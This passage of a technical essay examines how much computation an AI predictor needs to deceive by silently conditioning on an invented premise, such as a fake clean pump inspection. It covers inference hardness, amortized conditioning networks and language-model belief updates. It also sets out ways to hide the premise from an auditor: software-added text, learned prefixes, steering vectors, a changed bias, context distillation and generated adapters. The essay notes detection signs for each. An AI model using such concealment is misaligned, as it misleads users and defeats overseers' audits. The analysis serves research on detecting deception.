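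Networks that aren't trees also have a guaranteed limit on running time, as long as the premise restricts each variable separately. The version of variable elimination in *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) calculates the probability that every variable falls within its own set of permitted values. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such probabilities. Adding "the pressure wasn't high" to the evidence only shrinks one of the sets, so the limit stays the same.

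Someone who expects many queries to one network can do most of the computation in advance. Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, describe a method by Darwiche and Provan that compiles a fixed network into a structure that answers any query in time linear in the structure's size. Adding a premise about a variable in the network only changes the input to this structure. The structure can be exponentially large, but a system that uses this method and conditions only on real evidence has to build it too.

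The guarantees for whole networks don't rule out extra computation, though. A query without the invented premise may need only a small part of the network, and adding the premise can make the rest necessary too.

### Premises that make an easy query intractable

In a model of n fair coin tosses, the chance that the first coin lands heads is 1/2, which takes no computation to find. If a system adds the premise that a particular logical formula over the coins is true, the chance becomes the fraction of the formula's solutions in which the first coin is heads.

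Suppose three fair coins are flipped and we condition on the formula "(coin 1 or coin 2) and (coin 2 or coin 3)", where "coin 1" means that coin 1 lands heads. Five of the eight outcomes satisfy the formula, and coin 1 is heads in three of those, so the probability that coin 1 is heads given the formula is 60%. Listing the outcomes works for three coins, but a hundred coins have about 10³⁰ outcomes, which is too many to list.

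It might seem that a clever method could find this ratio without counting the solutions. A slightly more elaborate premise rules that out. Let φ be any formula over coins 2 to n, and let the premise be "either coin 1 is heads and φ is true, or coin 1 is tails and all the other coins are heads". If φ has S solutions, the premise holds in S outcomes where coin 1 is heads and in exactly one where it is tails. Therefore

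P(coin 1 is heads | premise) = S / (S + 1)

Anyone who can calculate this probability, p, can recover the number of solutions as p / (1 − p). For the formula with five solutions, p is 5/6, so p / (1 − p) is 5. Answering the query is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of any formula, even though the answer without the added premise is always 1/2.

A rough estimate of p would be enough to settle whether φ has any solutions, because p is 0 if it has none and at least 1/2 otherwise. Adding ten spare coins can widen this gap. If the premise leaves them free when coin 1 is heads and requires them all to be heads when coin 1 is tails, p is either 0 or at least 1,024 / 1,025, so even an estimate that might be off by 0.49 would be enough to distinguish the two cases. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* gives a matching limit for Bayesian networks in general, where estimating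 a posterior to within an absolute error of less than 0.5 is NP-hard.

The premise makes the calculation harder because it links the coins. Without it they are independent, so the treewidth is zero. The proof by Kwisthout and colleagues uses a very similar network. It has root variables whose values are all equally likely, a variable for each constraint, and a chain of "and" variables, the last of which is true only if every constraint holds. The probability of a root's value can be calculated without the constraint and "and" variables unless that last variable is observed, in which case the calculation involves the whole network.

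Some formulas are easy to condition on. For example, "(coin 1 or coin 2) and (coin 2 or coin 3) and (coin 3 or coin 4)" and so on links each coin only to the next, so the treewidth is 1, and variable elimination could handle a million coins. It becomes impractical only when the premise links the coins in a pattern with high treewidth.

The premise doesn't have to look like logic. Suppose that a hospital's model gives each nurse one of three shifts at random, and the premise is that no two nurses who share a piece of equipment worked the same shift. Two nurses who share nothing have a one in three chance of having worked the same shift before the premise is added. To compute that chance with the premise, the system has to count the ways of colouring a graph with three colours so that linked points always differ, which is another problem with no known efficient solution. The premise is short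 because the model already contains the complicated part, the record of who shares what.

### Quiet alarms and sounding alarms

Two premises about the same variables can require very different amounts of computation. For example, a noisy-OR model might relate 20 possible faults to 15 alarms. Each fault that is present may set off each alarm, independently of the others, and an alarm stays quiet only if no fault sets it off.

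Suppose the premise is that all 15 alarms stayed quiet. Then each fault was either absent or failed to trigger any alarm. This condition applies to each fault separately, so the probability of the premise is a product of 20 simple factors, one per fault, even though the faults can combine in about a million ways.

If the premise says that all 15 alarms sounded, the calculation no longer splits by fault, because any of several faults could explain each alarm. The direct method is to start from 1, subtract the probability that each single alarm was quiet, add back the probability that both alarms in each pair were quiet, and so on. This takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 products instead of one, and each further sounding alarm doubles the number.

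Cozman and Mauá cite the easy half of this as a well-known result and prove something similar for models that use strict logic. If every rule in a network uses only "and", queries take polynomial time as long as everything observed or asked about is positive. These queries are easy because a premise like "the pump passed its full check" just lists facts, namely that each part of the check passed. "The pump failed its full check" means only that at least one part failed, and a few such premises can form the kind of formula that made the coin example hard. Cozman and Mauá show that the problem is PP-complete once the query can also include negative assignments, which makes it as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy an arbitrary formula.

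The quiet alarms and passed checks in these examples are reassuring and take little computation to add as premises. Other reassuring premises, such as "at least one of the safeguards worked", take much more.

### Only the difference counts against the deceiver

If an honest query takes an hour and the same query with an invented premise takes an hour and a second, the deception adds one second. NP-hardness may explain the hour, but it applies to both systems. An honest system that has to explain 15 genuine alarms must compute the same 32,768 products as one that invented them. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* finds that several popular relaxations used for approximation don't really make inference more efficient in theory, and this limits a system whether or not its evidence is real.

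A system that silently assumes a clean inspection and reports the leak risk does the same calculation as an honest system whose operator asks, "Assuming that yesterday's inspection was clean, how likely is a leak?" Any system that can answer a hypothetical question in a reasonable time can therefore give the corresponding false answer just as quickly. Limiting its computation enough to prevent the false answer would also stop it from answering the hypothetical question.

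The coin example shows that the computation needed to condition on a premise can vary enormously, so the argument that deception is burdensome is right about some premises. But to rely on it, someone would have to show that most of the premises a deceiver could use are hard to condition on. That looks difficult, since the computation a premise requires has little to do with how misleading it is. To make people expect heads on the first coin, a system could condition on a complicated formula that made heads very likely. It could also just assume that the first coin is heads, which distorts the answer even more and takes no counting.

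Step counts like these apply only partly to a trained network. Variable elimination runs longer when the premise is hard. A network that answers in one forward pass does the same amount of computation for any input of a given size, so a hard premise would make its answers less accurate rather than slower.

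## When the network accepts the premise as input: one forward pass

If a pump network has an inspection slot, assuming a clean inspection takes no extra computation (m = 0), because the network does the same number of multiplications and additions whatever the slot contains. Whether the new answer is the right conditional probability depends on how the network learned to use the slot.

### How one network learns many conditionals

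The basic method comes from medicine, where one patient reports a fever and a cough and the next only a rash. *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* (Douglas, Zarov and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network, trained in four steps to take any combination of findings and return the probability of every disease and symptom in a Bayesian network.

1. Draw a complete sample from the Bayesian network, starting with the variables that depend on nothing else. For the pump, one sample might be "faulty, alarm, no leak, no clean inspection".
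2. Pick a masking probability at random between 0 and 1, and hide each variable with that probability.
3. Give the network what is left. In the simplest encoding, each variable has two bits, one for whether it is visible and one for its value.
4. Have the network output a probability for every variable, and adjust its weights to reduce the log loss against the complete sample.

Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often the event happens among samples with the same input. That frequency is the posterior, so the network can learn it without anyone calculating it. Out of 10,000 pump samples, about 730 have both an alarm and a clean inspection, and about 90 of those have a faulty pump. If the input contains only those two facts, the network gives all 730 samples the same probability. The best value is 90 / 730, or 12.3%, which is what Bayes' theorem gives.

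The encoding records whether a variable is visible, but not whether anyone has evidence for its value. Training the network to condition on real inspections therefore also trains it to condition on invented ones.

Because the masking probability varies, every number of visible variables is equally common in training. If each variable were instead hidden with probability 1/2, sparse queries would almost never appear. In a model with 100 variables, the chance of ten or fewer being visible would be about 1.5 in 10¹⁷, compared with 11% under the varying probability. A more recent paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), adds extra training examples at the extremes, hiding all candidate variables at once 5% of the time and showing them all 15% of the time.

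The best Universal Marginalizer had one hidden layer of 4,096 units. A network that size for the pump, with two input bits per variable, would have about 49,000 connections and need about 98,000 operations per query, with or without the invented inspection. An explicit model solves the same problem in only seven operations, or nine with the inspection.

### Training on data instead of a model

Often there is no Bayesian network to sample from. Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and George (2019), in *Learning undirected models via query training*, applied random masks to recorded data instead and scored their network only on the variables the masks hid. Its ten layers are modelled on ten rounds of belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates each variable's probabilities using those of its neighbours.

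They compared query training with two other ways of learning the same kind of model on nine datasets, hiding each variable with probability 0.5. The score was the network's log loss divided by that of a uniform guess, so lower is better. Query training did best on eight datasets. On the Connect 4 dataset it scored 0.148 and the next best method scored 0.238. On the DNA dataset it lost narrowly, 0.766 to 0.763.

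A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ possible masks, so training can cover only a tiny fraction. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that the amount of training needed should depend on the number of weights, not the number of possible queries, though they don't claim a guarantee. They also warn that the network risks "query overfitting" unless the training queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use.

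### Supplying a prior at run time

The Universal Marginalizer takes hard evidence, which fixes a variable's value. The query-trained network and the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE) can also take soft evidence, which only makes some values more probable than others. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) presents ACE as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which reads a list of items of any length. An item can be a data point, the value of a latent variable (a quantity behind the data, such as an infection rate) or a histogram that gives a prior for that latent variable.

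With a network like this, someone could distort the answers about the pump without mentioning an inspection, by entering a 1.5% prior for a fault instead of the honest 20%.

During training, the system first draws a prior at random and then draws the true value from that prior. Every training prior is therefore accurate, and the network learns to treat any prior it receives as accurate. Chang and colleagues tested this on three simulators, with priors centred near the true parameter values. A weak prior had a standard deviation of 25% of the parameter's range, and a strong one 10%. The table gives the typical error in the estimated parameters (the root mean squared error).

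| Simulator | No prior supplied | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (a randomly drifting quantity) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Spread of an infection | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Turin (a radio signal) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The priors helped on two simulators and made no visible difference on the other, where the data already determined the answer. A strong prior centred on a false value would pull the estimates for those two simulators towards that value, making them less accurate, and would have much less effect on the other.

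A supplied prior is one more item for the transformer to process, so m isn't quite zero here. Chang and colleagues put the computation for comparing items at roughly N² + NM for N items of evidence and M questions. With 50 of each, one extra item raises that from 5,000 to 5,151, or about 3%, and raises the rest of the computation by about 1%. The 3% increase is negligible next to the difference in running time between ACE and Simformer, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. On an ordinary processor, ACE took 0.05 seconds to produce 1,000 posterior samples for each of 100 datasets, and Simformer took about 130 minutes.

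Each prior in ACE covers a single latent variable, so a user can't state that two latent variables are probably equal. ACE also currently handles only a few latent variables.

### Recent work on samplers

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns networks that generate whole samples from a conditional distribution. Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and run the network repeatedly to turn it into a realistic sample. To condition the sample, the sampler holds the known variables fixed while the unknown ones change. Each sample takes many forward passes, but an extra premise doesn't add any if the number of steps is fixed in advance.

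*Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering* (2026) gives a formal argument that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one masked model recovers the correct joint posterior for every pattern of known and unknown variables that could appear in training. With limited data, accuracy can vary between patterns. *Controllable diffusion-based generation for multi-channel biological data* (2025) uses random masks in the same way but justifies them only by experiment.

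### Premises written as sentences

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so any sentence can serve as a condition if it comes first. Pachet and Roy (2026) point out in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that conditioning on an opening passage is immediate, because the model just continues from that passage. The proposed Predictor also takes its conditions as sentences.

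An ordinary language model and the Predictor condition on slightly different things. The language model computes what text tends to follow the words "yesterday's inspection found the pump sound", and those words could easily be the start of an accident report. The Predictor is supposed to compute what is probable if the statement is true.

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. (If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those count.) For a model with 6.4 billion parameters, a 200-token query takes about 2.6 trillion operations. Adding a 20-token premise increases the computation by a tenth, or about 0.26 trillion operations.

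This leaves out the work of attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier tokens. That work grows faster than the text, since 220 tokens involve 21% more pairs than 200. At this length, though, it adds less than 1% to the total in a standard 6.4-billion-parameter transformer with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

If the premise comes before the query, the system can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every later query. The 0.26 trillion operations, K, are then done only once. Each query adds m, the roughly 2 billion operations its 200 tokens need to attend to the 20 stored ones, which is less than a thousandth of the operations for the query itself.

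A model that writes out its reasoning makes the premise even cheaper in relative terms. If it writes 400 tokens before answering the 200-token query, processing the premise afresh adds about 3%. If it writes 16,900, the premise adds about 0.1%. Those two lengths are the lowest and highest averages among seven models that Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested on probability questions. (The estimate assumes that the premise doesn't change how much the model writes.)

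### Errors on rare premises and unfamiliar masks

An answer that takes little compute isn't much use to a deceiver if it doesn't match the premise. Douglas and colleagues tested the Universal Marginalizer's accuracy by comparing its outputs with posteriors they had estimated from 300 million samples. The mean error was 0.0052, or about half a percentage point, but the largest error for each set of evidence averaged 0.30. So for a typical set of evidence, most variables were nearly right, but at least one was off by about 30 percentage points.

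Importance sampling could reduce such errors. It draws random samples guided by a rough answer, then reweights them to fit the explicit model. When the network's output helped to guide the samples, the estimates exceeded a 95% correlation with the true posteriors after 250,000 samples, compared with 92% after 2 million samples without the network. This correction takes far more computation than a forward pass and also requires the explicit model. An honest user who wanted the same accuracy would have to make the same correction.

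Errors are likely to be worse for rare evidence because the network was trained on fewer examples of it. If a premise is true in one sample in a million, 10 million training samples contain about ten cases of it, and random masking hides it in about half of those.

A misleading premise doesn't have to be rare, though. Because P(X and E) can't exceed P(X), a premise E that changes the probability of X to P(X | E) must satisfy

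P(E) ≤ P(X) / P(X | E)

A premise that raises the probability of something from 1% to 90% can therefore have a probability of at most 1.1%. For a premise that lowers the probability of X, the same formula applies to "not X". After an alarm, the invented clean inspection cuts the leak risk from 35.2% to 7.9%, so the chance of no leak rises from 64.8% to 92.1%. A premise with this effect can have a probability of up to 64.8 / 92.1, or 70%. The clean inspection has a probability of 28% after an alarm, so training would include plenty of examples. A reassuring premise has to be rare only when the danger is close to certain. For example, a premise that cuts a 99% risk to 1% can't be more probable than about 1%.

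Contradictory evidence is different. Suppose an alarm can't sound without power, and someone enters "alarm sounded" and "power off". An exact algorithm would end up dividing zero by zero, which at least reveals the problem. A network returns a number anyway, but no training sample contained that combination, so training never corrected the network's output for it.

Networks can also fail when ordinary values appear in an unfamiliar pattern. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues describe what happens if training hides only one variable at a time. Suppose two sensors nearly always agree, and a third is weakly related to both. The network learns to predict the first sensor from the second and ignore the third. If a later query hides the second sensor too, the network has to predict the first from the third, which it never learned to do.

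*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its standard training adds noise to every variable at once, but conditional sampling needs inputs in which the known variables are clean and the others noisy. In theory the ideal network handles such inputs, and the trained network did in low dimensions but failed in high dimensions. The method therefore adds a training term that puts noise on only a random subset of the variables. This extra training happens only once and doesn't slow later queries.

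### How far language models move on a premise

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) made the most direct single-pass measurement for language models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They took probabilities from the models' next-token predictions, with no written reasoning. In one example, the text states that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and they measured how far this shifts the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author.

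Bayes' theorem predicts the size of the shift from the model's own estimate of how much more likely an Austen reader is than a Shakespeare reader to make the statement about social observers. Imran and colleagues compared the predicted and actual shifts in 6,460 cases. The correlation ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 in their table to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models generally did better. The shifts went in the predicted direction in 64% to 76% of cases.

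The shifts were also too small. For every unit of expected shift in log-odds, the models moved by 0.30 to 0.48 units. If that carried over to the pump, the clean inspection would divide the odds of a fault by between 2.3 and 3.8 instead of 16. The probability of a fault would fall from 20% to between 6% and 10%, not to 1.5%.

Updating too little isn't necessarily incoherent. A network that always divided the odds by 3.8 would be conditioning correctly on weaker evidence, such as a second-hand report of the inspection. The distortion would be milder but still consistent. The scatter is a more serious problem, because even a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the models' updates unexplained, so the effective strength of the premise would vary from one question to the next.

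These were pretrained models with no further tuning, and small by 2026 standards. Potash's test from October 2026 used much stronger ones. Each model read a set of records, such as an inspection log, and then estimated the probability of an event in two ways: directly, and by averaging over a hidden cause, as in the averaging check on the pump. Every question went into a separate conversation, so a model couldn't look back at its earlier answers. (*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language models' forecasts both ways, treats consistency within one chat as the weaker requirement.)

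| Model | Average gap between the two estimates (log-odds) | Average error of the direct estimate (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

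For the two most coherent models, the gaps average less than 2 percentage points. Understating only the headline leak risk, as in the crude lie about the pump, creates a gap of 1.55 in log-odds, several times larger than any model's ordinary inconsistency. If the model applied a premise evenly to every question, the premise would add no gap.

The models were much more consistent than accurate, since every average error in the table is larger than the corresponding gap. But Potash also found that within each model, answers with large gaps tended to be less accurate.

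The models' coherence depended heavily on the type of record. No model's average gap exceeded 0.055 on records that stated every probability and came from one of the simpler synthetic tasks. On records that used phrases like "most sources are careful", and where the event depended on several linked claims, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. An invented premise in ordinary prose, with consequences several steps away, seems closer to the second case.

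These answers came after hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so they don't show what the models could do in a single forward pass. But they do bear on whether coherence takes extra computation. The two most coherent models wrote the least. When a model reasoned for longer about a question Potash had reworded, its answers didn't become reliably more coherent.

Training can improve conditioning without any written reasoning. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a 9-billion-parameter model that recommends one of three flights. Over five rounds, the model sees which flight the user preferred and should infer from those choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They read its recommendation from the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2" and "3".

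| Training | Agreement with the exact Bayesian recommendation |
|---|---|
| None for this task | Close to chance (one in three) |
| On the user's true choices | 69% |
| On the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program | 84% |

All three versions do the same amount of computation per token, so the improvement takes extra computation only once, during fine-tuning. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of the two fine-tuned versions, as expected if they condition properly. When the Bayesian-trained version was wrong, it usually favoured the exact program's second choice over its last choice, with average probabilities of 52% and 17%.

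The network's conditioning is only approximate. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.206% of the tested pairs of statements satisfied all four of its coherence conditions to within 10⁻⁸. An approximate network would hardly ever pass such a strict test, whether its premise was real or invented, so an auditor would have to look for deviations from coherence that are unusually large for that network.

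### Why no manageable network is exact for every premise

More training can shrink these errors, but for some premises only up to a limit. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* for standard autoregressive models, which generate text one symbol at a time and do limited computation for each symbol.

The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by one of its solutions, a string of 1s (true) and 0s (false). It is easy to check such a text by substituting the values into the formula, but predicting the first symbol after the formula is hard because it requires knowing whether the formula has a solution that starts with 1.

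To show how hard this is, Lin and colleagues turn any formula into a related one that always has a solution, but has one starting with 1 only if the original formula can be satisfied. The coin premise in the previous section worked in much the same way. A model that gave the right probability for that first symbol would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in the time it takes to predict one symbol.

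The proof restricts only the model's size and running time, which can grow with the length of the text but must stay within some fixed power of it. Training can use any amount of data and computation, and the weights could even come from an all-knowing oracle. No such model gets all the probabilities right, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. This assumption is slightly stronger than the usual P ≠ NP. It means that satisfiability can't be solved in polynomial time, even with stored advice of polynomial size.

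Lin and colleagues show that no model of this kind, even one that can make random choices, can approximate the correct probabilities to within any constant factor on every input.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) contains a theorem that is closer to the case of an added premise. The theorem concerns an efficient autoregressive model conditioned on its complete text passing an efficient yes-or-no test. If P ≠ NP, there are models and tests for which no efficient autoregressive model has the same set of possible texts as the conditioned model, so none can match its probabilities either.

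*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more familiar example. You can easily write a document that gives a large number and its two prime factors by picking the primes first and multiplying them. But a language model that could correctly continue "The prime factors of m are" for any such number m could factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The premise here is a single number, which is short for a prompt.

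This is compatible with the point that conditioning on an opening passage is immediate, because the two points concern different distributions. Pachet and Roy take the model's own distribution as given, so whatever it predicts after the passage is the correct conditional. They show that exact conditioning becomes intractable in general when the condition concerns later text, such as a requirement that the text end at exactly the fiftieth token. Lin and colleagues ask whether the model's predictions could match a separate, true distribution. A premise at the start of a prompt always gives the model's own conditional, which may be far from the true one.

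The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't rule out a network that handles every 20-token premise about a pump correctly, and a large enough network could store the answers for short inputs. Like the earlier hardness results, the theorems apply to genuine evidence as well as invented evidence.

Lin and colleagues describe several ways around the limit: a model can have exponentially many weights, run for much longer on each symbol, or generate intermediate text before the visible answer. A deceiver whose premise needed intermediate text would no longer get its answers from one forward pass. It would have to generate that text and keep it out of the record.

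## When the visible query lacks the premise: where the network could hold it

Adding a sentence about yesterday's inspection to a query takes very little extra computation, but anyone who reads the query can see the sentence. To condition silently, a system has to keep the premise somewhere else. The premise could be in text that surrounding software adds, in stored vectors that replace text, in a vector added to the network's internal calculations, or in the weights.

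Engineers developed all of these to avoid wasting computation on repeated text, because many products send a model the same instructions or notes with every request.

### Text that software adds

Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, describes MidBrain, a typical memory product that keeps notes about each user and adds the same notes to most requests. In one test, these notes had a median length of 1,451 tokens, none of which the user had typed.

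Software could add "yesterday's inspection found the pump sound" in the same way, and the network would do the same computation as if the user had typed it. The premise is still in words, so a log of the network's full input would contain it, but an auditor who sees only what the user typed would miss it.

### Prefixes and vectors without words

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results as vectors for reuse. Prefix-tuning trains a set of such vectors directly, and the model treats them as if they came from text at the start of its input, even though they don't have to match any words. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes these vectors as more expressive than prompts made of words, and reports that longer prefixes have a negligible effect on speed.

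Using a learned prefix of 20 positions takes as much computation as using a stored 20-token sentence. Either takes less than a thousandth of the computation for a 200-token query. A one-position prefix would take about a twentieth as much as the 20-position prefix.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace a very long document, such as a company's financial filings, with a learned prefix. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. To avoid this, they have the model write practice conversations about the document. They then adjust the prefix, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the model's predictions with the prefix match those it makes with the full document. Across their benchmarks, the prefixes matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and the system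 produced 26.4 times as many tokens per second when serving many users. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports typical compression of 10 to 100 times.

A log of the input tokens wouldn't show such a prefix, but someone who inspected the running system could find it, because software has to load it from somewhere.

According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a prefix mainly rescales what attention would have produced without it and adds a vector that depends on the query. A simpler method is to add a steering vector, which is the same for every query, to the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next).

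In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors on questions that Qwen3-8B, an open language model, could answer correctly. They gave the model two different false answers to each question, one in the input text and the other in an adapter, a small set of weight changes that *SHINE* (2026) generates from text. The model gave the answer from the input text in 57% of cases, the one from the adapter in 27% and the true one in 9%.

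They then ran the model on 1,000 of these questions with and without the adapter, and averaged the change in activations just before the answer, keeping only the part at right angles to the original activations. Adding this one vector on 100 new questions moved probability towards the adapter's answers and away from the text's. A second vector, derived from the text in the same way, moved probability towards the text's answers.

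A single constant vector can therefore have a consistent effect on questions about unrelated facts. But these vectors switched the model between two sources of information. The false facts came from the text and the adapter, so the experiment doesn't show that a vector could carry a particular premise.

In the 6.4-billion-parameter model from the previous section, adding a vector of 4,096 numbers to each token of a 200-token query takes about 0.8 million additions, a tiny fraction of the trillions of operations needed to process the query. Many layers have a bias, a constant that they add to their result whatever the input. Someone could add the vector to that bias once, which would eliminate the extra additions and make m exactly zero.

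### One changed bias in the pump network

The pump shows what a single bias can do. Bayes' theorem is simplest in log-odds, because each independent piece of evidence just adds a number. A faulty pump has odds of 1 to 4, so its log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. An alarm adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and a quiet alarm subtracts the same amount. A small network could therefore calculate

z = −1.39 + 2.20a

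where a is 1 if the alarm sounded, −1 if it stayed quiet and 0 if nobody knows. The network turns z into the probability of a fault, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and calculates its other answers from p. The leak risk, for example, is 0.02 + 0.48p.

The clean inspection adds ln(0.05/0.8) = −2.77. Someone can build it into the network by changing the bias from −1.39 to −4.16. After an alarm, z is then −1.96 instead of 0.81, so the probability of a fault is 12.3% instead of 69.2%. All six answers in the original pump table change to their values under the premise. The network does as many multiplications and additions as before, so m is zero and K is one subtraction.

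The changed bias behaves differently from the premise when someone asks about the inspection. This network calculates the probability of a clean inspection from p, as 0.05p + 0.8(1 − p), and gets 78.8%. Exact conditioning would give 100%, and the network would give 65% without the invented premise. Its answers are still coherent, because they are correct for a pump that had only a 1.5% chance of a fault before the inspection, as if another, unmentioned inspection had found it sound. Asking about the suspected premise would therefore reveal much less here than it would with exact conditioning, which it would expose at once.

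Questions that contradict the premise no longer cause a division by zero either. If the inspection did not find the pump to be sound, this network puts the leak risk at 5.3%, but the correct figure is 28.1%.

### If each answer has its own path

The single bias works because every answer passes through the same estimate of a fault. A network might instead have learned each answer separately, with one set of weights for the leak risk and another for the alarm. Each set would then need its own change, and the changes would not all be the same size.

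| Question | Change in log-odds needed |
|---|---|
| Is the pump faulty? | −2.77 |
| The alarm sounded: is the pump faulty? | −2.77 |
| Will the alarm sound? | −1.02 |
| Will there be a leak? | −1.54 |
| The alarm sounded: will there be a leak? | −1.84 |
| The alarm stayed quiet: will there be a leak? | −0.47 |

One new bias isn't enough even for the leak path, because the right change depends on the alarm. Subtracting 1.54 from every leak answer would correct the overall risk but make the other two answers wrong, and the answers would fail the averaging check.

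Separate paths don't slow the network, since multiplying by a changed weight takes no longer than multiplying by the original one, but they do increase the information needed to specify the distortion. This matters for the claim by Bengio and colleagues that dangerous Predictors are rare. The 10,000 false judgements in their chatbot example count as a single error only if they all pass through a shared estimate. If each had its own path, they would be much closer to 10,000 independent errors.

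### Context distillation

Nobody can find the right bias in a large language model by hand, but training can find weights with a similar effect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls the method context distillation. It uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees a context C before each query, and the student sees only the query. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

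D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's and grows as they differ more. For the pump network, the teacher would have "yes" in the inspection slot and the student would have "unknown". After successful training, the student gives the distorted answers even though its inspection slot is still set to "unknown".

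The 2021 paper proposed this because a prompt takes up limited space in the input and wastes computation and memory. It also explains why ordinary training on the prompt isn't equivalent. That makes the model more likely to produce text like the prompt, whereas distillation teaches it what to predict given the prompt. (Training on documents that assert a premise is a different method, with its own costs.)

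In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher also writes out its reasoning, and the student learns to give the final answer directly, so its output contains neither the context nor the reasoning. A newer version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), trains the student on responses it generates without the context, moving its predictions towards the teacher's.

After distillation, supplying the original context again can change a network's answers. In the pump network with the changed bias, entering a real clean inspection lowers the probability of a fault from 1.5% to 0.1%, because the network counts the inspection twice. Exact conditioning would leave it at 1.5%. Similarly, *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled language model the same context as text can make it perform worse. An extra training objective reduced the harm in 12 of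 14 configurations. An auditor could look for this effect by entering a suspected premise and checking whether the answers change.

### When a context equals a change in weights

Recent theory gives a formula for the weight change. In a transformer layer, a small feed-forward network processes the output of attention, starting by multiplying it by a matrix W. For one token of the query, let a be the output of attention without the premise and a′ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the smallest change to W that can replace the premise is

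ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying this by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals |a|². So without the premise, the changed layer computes (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, which is what the original layer computes with the premise. Most transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and in those a bias has to change too. Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind of layer in Google's Gemma models, but notes that the update is unstable in low-precision arithmetic.

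Because a and a′ differ for every token, the exact ΔW does too. Calculating it also requires running attention with the premise, which saves no computation. To hold the premise without extra computation at run time, the network needs one fixed change that works for all queries. Dherin and colleagues approximate this with the single update that best fits up to 100 sample queries. The update worked better on held-out queries when they used more samples, but they tested it only in a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems. A fixed change is exact in the special case of the pump network, because the inspection adds −2.77 whatever the alarm's state.

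### Networks that generate adapters from documents

Distillation needs a new round of training for every context, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) amortize this training by training a second network, a hypernetwork, on many documents. The hypernetwork then takes a new document and, in one forward pass, outputs an adapter that imitates the result of distillation.

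The adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an existing weight matrix in each layer. Its rank here is 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. In the 6.4-billion-parameter transformer, the B and A matrices would contain about 5 million numbers across all 32 layers. Running them alongside the original weights would add about 0.08% to the computation per token. Adding BA to the weights once would reduce m to zero.

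Charakorn and colleagues compared their hypernetwork with ordinary distillation on 100 reading-comprehension examples, using a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it does with the passage in its input.

| Method | Score | Time to absorb one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 8.8 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 seconds |
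| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 seconds |

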